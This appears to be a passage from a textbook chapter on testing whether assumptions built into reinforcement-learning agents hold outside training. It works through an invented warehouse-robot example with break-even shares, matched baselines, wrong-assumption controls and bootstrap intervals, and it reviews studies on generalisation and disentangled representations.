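Good training scores don't show that an assumption will hold in deployment, whether it comes from a physics textbook, the robot's design or a language model. The engineer therefore has to test the agent outside its training contexts, including in contexts where she expects the assumption to fail.

### Two test sets and a break-even point

A researcher should first write the assumption down precisely enough that a colleague could tell in which contexts it is true. "The robot treats boxes separately" is too vague. "The right way to lift a box doesn't depend on the other boxes" is better, because it is true when the boxes stand apart and false when they lean on each other.

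Ejaz and Bareinboim did this formally for their traffic scenes. As their theory predicted, their networks succeeded on cars with the same related objects as in training, or fewer, and failed on a car with more. The failure is valuable evidence because a network can succeed for many reasons but is much less likely to fail by chance exactly where the theory predicts.

The next step is to build one test set where the assumption holds and one where it fails. For example, a warehouse robot might train with up to five boxes, always well apart. Both test sets have twelve boxes. In one the boxes stand apart, and in the other every box leans against another. Floor size, lighting and distance to the dock are the same in both.

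| Success rate (invented) | Boxes apart, assumption true | Boxes touching, assumption false |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the assumption | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Agent without it | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The assumption raises the success rate by 0.30 where it is true and lowers it by 0.15 where it is false. The agent without the assumption drops by only 0.05 when boxes touch, so touching boxes aren't much harder in themselves, and most of the 0.50 drop for the agent with the assumption comes from the assumption.

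If p is the share of deployment jobs in which the boxes stand apart, the assumption changes the average success rate by

0.30 × p − 0.15 × (1 − p).

This is positive when p is above 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. In general,

break-even share = loss / (gain + loss).

The assumption raises the success rate by 0.165 at p = 0.7 and lowers it by 0.06 at p = 0.2. The formula can also weight failures by severity. If a failure among touching boxes brings down a stack and is three times as bad as an ordinary failure, the loss counts as 0.45 and the break-even share rises to 60%.

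A single average over the test contexts would hide this. If the assumption holds in a third of them, both agents average 0.467, and the researcher concludes that the assumption makes no difference. If it holds in 90% of them, the agent with the assumption averages 0.75 and the other 0.495, so the assumption seems to help a lot. The result depends on the mix of contexts the researcher put in the test set, and nobody knows that mix when a benchmark generates its levels from seeds.

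The generalisation gap is even less informative by itself. It is close to zero for a random policy, and Kirk and colleagues add that a method can shrink it by lowering the training score without changing the test score. If the test contexts are easier than the training contexts, the gap can also be zero even though some of what the agent learned did not carry over.

### Fair baselines and a deliberately wrong assumption

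For the comparison to be fair, the two agents must differ only in the assumption. The baseline should have about as many parameters as the agent with the assumption, train in the same contexts for the same number of steps, and get as much tuning.

A model with a built-in assumption can have far more parameters than its baseline. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image classifiers to recognise unseen combinations of properties such as shape and colour. Giving each property its own network, which is one way to build in the assumption that the properties are separate, added about 600% more parameters than a standard classifier has, so the fair baseline would be a standard network about seven times the usual size. The researchers' own design, the Attribute Invariant Network, added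 only 16% and improved accuracy over the baselines by 23.43%, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Hard constraints create the opposite problem because they remove free parameters. In the mirror-symmetric CartPole layer, only four of the eight weights were free. It is safest to test both an ordinary layer of the same width, which has twice as many weights to fit, and a narrower one with the same number of free weights.

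Equal tuning means making the same number of attempts to find good settings for each agent. The settings may differ, because different designs can need very different ones. Abreu and colleagues didn't give plain PPO equal tuning in their experiments on the four-legged robot.

Two further agents make the scores easier to interpret. One trains in the test contexts and shows roughly what is achievable there. If this agent succeeds with touching boxes only half the time, the baseline's 0.45 is already close to the limit. The other receives only part of the assumption, which helps identify the part that matters. Ejaz and Bareinboim included both. They also found that for one of their three test cars, a simpler predictor with no causal assumptions did well too, because nothing influenced both that car and the pedestrians in its path. The causal assumptions were therefore unnecessary for that car,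 even if they were true.

The engineer should also build a version of the agent that has the same architecture but a false assumption. For a mirror-symmetric network, she could swap the wrong pair of joints. For a relational network, she could keep the number of links between objects but attach them at random.

| Correct version | Wrong version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Hurts | The content of the assumption matters |
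| Helps | Helps equally | Something else matters, such as having fewer weights to fit |
| No effect | Hurts | The agent had already learned the rule from its data |
| No effect | No effect | The agent ignores the added component |

A wrong version of an assumption can still help. For example, networks with a built-in rotation symmetry did better than ordinary networks at comparing pictures of toy ducks, even after the pictures were distorted so that the symmetry no longer applied.

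A wrong version of the assumption is most informative when it fits the training contexts as well as the correct version does. If an agent using the wrong version already fails in training, its poor test score shows only that it never learned the task. The additive and product rules for braking make a good pair because both fit the whole L shape of training contexts, so any difference between their test scores comes from the assumption.

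### How much violation, and how much data

Assumptions are rarely just true or false, so the engineer should also test the cases in between. The next table continues the invented example.

| Share of boxes touching another | With the assumption | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.49 | +0.19 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.48 | +0.07 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
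| 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The two agents perform equally well when about two thirds of the boxes touch another box. This threshold is more useful than the break-even share alone, because the robot can count touching boxes before it starts a job. If its sensors are reliable, it can use the policy with the assumption when fewer boxes touch and the other policy when more do. If the assumption is a symmetry, the engineer can also compare the measured loss with the minimum error she calculated in advance.

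The number of training contexts matters because an assumption substitutes for data, as it did for the robot steering on a slope. The engineer should therefore repeat the comparison with, say, 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 training contexts, keeping the total number of training steps fixed so that only variety changes. Suppose the agent without the assumption needs 400 contexts to perform as well as the agent with it does after training on 50. The assumption then saves 350 contexts, and she can estimate what collecting them would cost.

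### Whether the agent uses the assumption

An agent can score well for an unintended reason, as in CoinRun. The warehouse robot with the assumption might succeed more often only because its network happens to move the arm more slowly.

The best check is to change one input and see whether the action changes. If a robot handles each box separately, moving a box at the far end of the hall shouldn't change how it grips the one in front of it. If a policy is supposed to use the friction value it receives, a false value should make it brake differently. If its braking stays the same, the policy isn't using that value, and its good score comes from something else. Adding irrelevant numbers to the context, as in the experiments with the Decision Adapter, tests for the opposite fault, relying on inputs that don't matter.

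An engineer can also look inside the network to see whether a structure she built into one layer persists in later layers. This check turned out to be important in the research on disentangled representations described below.

### Seeds, averages and intervals

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists causes including random initial weights, exploration, the order in which the agent replays stored experience, and small inconsistencies in GPU calculations. It calls a result from one seed an anecdote. Testing a single trained agent in 1,000 episodes measures that agent precisely but doesn't show how another training run would turn out.

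Suppose success rates in the warehouse example vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. With five runs of each agent, the 95% interval for the loss of 0.15 is about −0.04 to 0.34, so there may be no loss at all. With 20 runs of each, the interval is 0.06 to 0.24 for the loss and 0.21 to 0.39 for the gain. Combining the extremes of these two intervals gives a break-even share between 13% and 53%, so even 20 runs leave a ratio like this one very uncertain.

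Combining extremes exaggerates the doubt somewhat. A bootstrap interval is better:

1. From the 20 runs with the assumption, draw 20 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Do the same for the 20 runs without it.
2. Calculate the gain, the loss and the break-even share from the runs drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

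Each run that the engineer draws should bring both of its test scores with it, because the same trained agent produced them.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case for this kind of reporting in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to see what a typical study would have found. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much between samples that they estimated a reliable comparison would need 50 to 100 runs, while most published studies had used three or five. The median was also biased. For one algorithm, it differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, when the algorithm's advantage over a rival was 0.08.

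They recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately for each game because agents are trained separately on each game. Its confidence intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap as the default. Student's t, the textbook alternative, can give a tighter interval from the same data, but researchers should first check that the scores fit its assumptions. The scores often don't, since some runs may learn a task while others fail completely.

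Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean to the median. To compute it, they pool the runs from all tasks and average the middle half of the scores. A few outliers can't dominate the result, and it takes far fewer runs than the median for an equally precise estimate.

For a targeted assumption, though, the interquartile mean can hide the failures that the test was supposed to find. Suppose the assumption holds in three quarters of the test contexts, and every run scores 0.80 there and 0.30 in the others. The scores of 0.30 make up exactly the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean discards, so it is 0.80, while the ordinary mean is 0.675. Calculating the interquartile mean separately for each test set solves this problem. A performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, avoids it by plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

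Another of their measures is the probability of improvement, the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, with ten runs per game, this probability was only 50% to 70% for many published improvements, and 40% to 50% for one. Some of these methods may do nothing. But a method that wins 90% of the time on half of the games and 30% on the other half also averages 60%, and it would be very useful to an engineer who knew which games it helped on.

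Testing many conditions creates false positives. Testing five degrees of violation with each of four numbers of training contexts makes 20 comparisons. Even if the assumption had no effect, about one of the 95% confidence intervals would exclude zero by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which would use 99.75% intervals here.

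### When standard algorithms beat specialised ones

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer et al., 2018) reported an early comparison of this kind. It took two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, and added two schemes meant to improve generalisation. EPOpt trains mostly on the worst-performing tenth of episodes, on the assumption that an agent prepared for the hardest conditions will cope with new ones. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts two episodes, on the assumption that the agent can work out the physics from experience.

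The researchers tested every combination on six control tasks with adjustable physics, such as the strength of a motor or the density of a robot's torso. They tuned the main training settings for every algorithm using only its performance in the training conditions. The table shows average success rates over five runs. RL² used a recurrent network, which has memory, and the other agents in the table used networks without memory.

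| Algorithm | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | 29.9% | 21.4% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that standard algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised schemes. The main exception was EPOpt with PPO, which beat plain PPO on both measures in the three tasks with continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, but did worse in the three where the agent picks from a short list. Averaging over all six tasks hides this difference, just as averaging results for separate and touching boxes would hide the difference between those cases.

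A matched baseline also changes the interpretation of the RL² results. When PPO without RL² used a recurrent network, its extrapolation score fell to 21.6%, almost the same as RL² with PPO, so the poor result there probably reflects the recurrent network more than RL². With A2C, the recurrent baseline scored 60.8%, so RL² did make extrapolation worse.

The extrapolation score also has weaknesses. It combines three tests, and in two of them the agents trained under a single fixed setting of the physics, so EPOpt had no range of conditions from which to pick the hardest. In the extreme test conditions, every parameter was outside the trained range at once, so a failure can't be traced to any one of them. EPOpt and RL² were meant as general-purpose techniques. Their failures are a reason to include strong standard baselines, but they aren't evidence against assumptions aimed at one kind of variation.

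### Disentangled representations

A disentangled representation stores each factor of variation separately, for example using one number for an object's shape and another for its position. A network with such a representation seems like it should handle new combinations of shape and position, since it could set the two numbers independently.

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested whether disentanglement helps networks generalise, using networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then redraw it. In one test, training included squares on the left of the image and other shapes on both sides, but never a square on the right. The networks failed to redraw squares on the right. The more disentangled networks typically drew one of the other shapes in the right place. The degree of disentanglement did not affect how well the networks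 generalised.

This was a strong test for two reasons. First, the researchers varied how much they withheld. When they withheld only one narrow combination out of 243, all the networks succeeded, presumably because training included very similar images. Second, they bypassed the compression step and gave the drawing part of the network the true factors, perfectly separated, but it still failed.

A follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), showed that the compression step fails too. Networks whose representations were almost perfectly disentangled on the training images encoded unseen combinations incorrectly, often with values close to those of familiar images. The researchers suggest that some earlier successes came from tests that withheld too few combinations.

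A more recent paper, *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), explains the failure. The networks had to draw a blurred spot at a given position, with the horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y supplied as separate inputs. The training data left out every position in a central square but covered each value of x and y elsewhere. When given a position in the square, the networks drew several spots, roughly an overlay of training images that shared either its x or its y.

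Liang and colleagues then measured how separate x and y remained at each layer:

separation = 1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

Here g_xx and g_yy measure how strongly the layer responds to a small change in x and in y, and g_xy measures the overlap between the two responses. The score is 1 if there is no overlap and 0.5 if the responses are identical. It fell from layer to layer, so the network was mixing factors that it had received separately. The network learned to draw spots in new positions from little data when changes to its architecture or specially chosen training images forced it to turn the separate coordinates into the same pixel format as the output. The original assumption covered only the input, but the factors have to stay separate all the way to the output.

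Camposampiero and colleagues help explain why studies disagreed. They describe each test by a number c, the fewest factors that any test combination shares with its closest training example. Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour, and the test object is a small blue cube. With c = 2, training includes a near match, such as a small red cube. With c = 1, the closest training example may share only the colour. A network that treats size and shape as a single factor can pass the test at c = 2, because training included small cubes, but it can't pass at c = 1. Earlier studies had used different values of c, so their scores weren't comparable. When the amount and variety of training data were held fixed, accuracy mostly rose with c. At c = 0, where some values are entirely new, no model generalised properly on any of the six datasets.

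Other recent results are more favourable to disentanglement. *FlowComposer* (2026) removed the component that separates attributes from objects in an image classifier, leaving the rest of the network and the training procedure unchanged. Scores on unseen combinations fell clearly on every dataset, even though the component's separation was imperfect and sometimes discarded useful information. Removing a component normally removes its parameters too, so the comparison would be more convincing if the component had been replaced with another of equal size.

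*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives the structure a model's representation must have if the model generalises perfectly. Under the paper's conditions, the factors' representations must add together and point in perpendicular directions. This is compatible with the failures above, because a structure can be necessary without being sufficient. Even so, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear, and notes failures when factors interact.

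This work overturned the claim that separate factors are sufficient, but a narrower claim looks much better supported. The results all come from image models, so an engineer who wants to rely on them for an agent would need to test them again.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to tune on the test contexts. Suppose 20 settings all have a true success rate of 0.50, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 20 will appear to score about 0.59. Choosing settings on separate contexts avoids this. Camposampiero and colleagues used a tenth of their training data to choose settings, and found that selection methods designed for new combinations did no better.

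Reporting the best score reached during training has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues report that the published scores for an algorithm called CURL were the maximum reached during training, while those for DER, an older rival, were taken at the end of training. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result.

Another error is to call a combination new when it appeared in training, as happened in Box-World and in a popular set of maze recordings. A short program can compare every test combination with everything the agent received, including abandoned routes, stored experience and artificially generated examples. If a pretrained model's training data are secret, researchers should state that outsiders can't make this check.

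Researchers may also credit an assumption for an improvement that came from extra capacity. This mistake is hard to notice when the capacity is outside the policy, such as in a planner that searches longer or a simulator that supplies extra experience.

### What to report

A report on a targeted assumption should include:

- the assumption in one sentence, with a rule for deciding whether a given context satisfies it;
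- the training contexts, both test sets, and how close each test context is to its nearest training context;
- the parameters, training steps, computing time and tuning attempts for every agent, and the contexts used for tuning;
- separate scores for each test set, including those of the wrong version and of an agent trained in the test contexts;
- the number of runs, the score of every run, and intervals for the gain, the loss and the break-even share;
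- the evidence that the agent uses the assumption as intended;
- the estimated share of deployment contexts that satisfy the assumption, and where the estimate comes from.

The last item often gets the least attention, although the decision depends on it. Suppose the engineer inspects 50 real warehouse jobs and finds that the boxes stand apart in 20 of them. Her estimate of 40% is above the break-even share of one third, but the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 54%. If the share stayed at 40% over 300 jobs, the interval would narrow to between 34% and 46%, just above one third, though the break-even share itself would still be uncertain. Inspecting another 250 jobs may well take fewer resources than another 20 training runs, but she needs both before she can be confident that the assumption will help overall.
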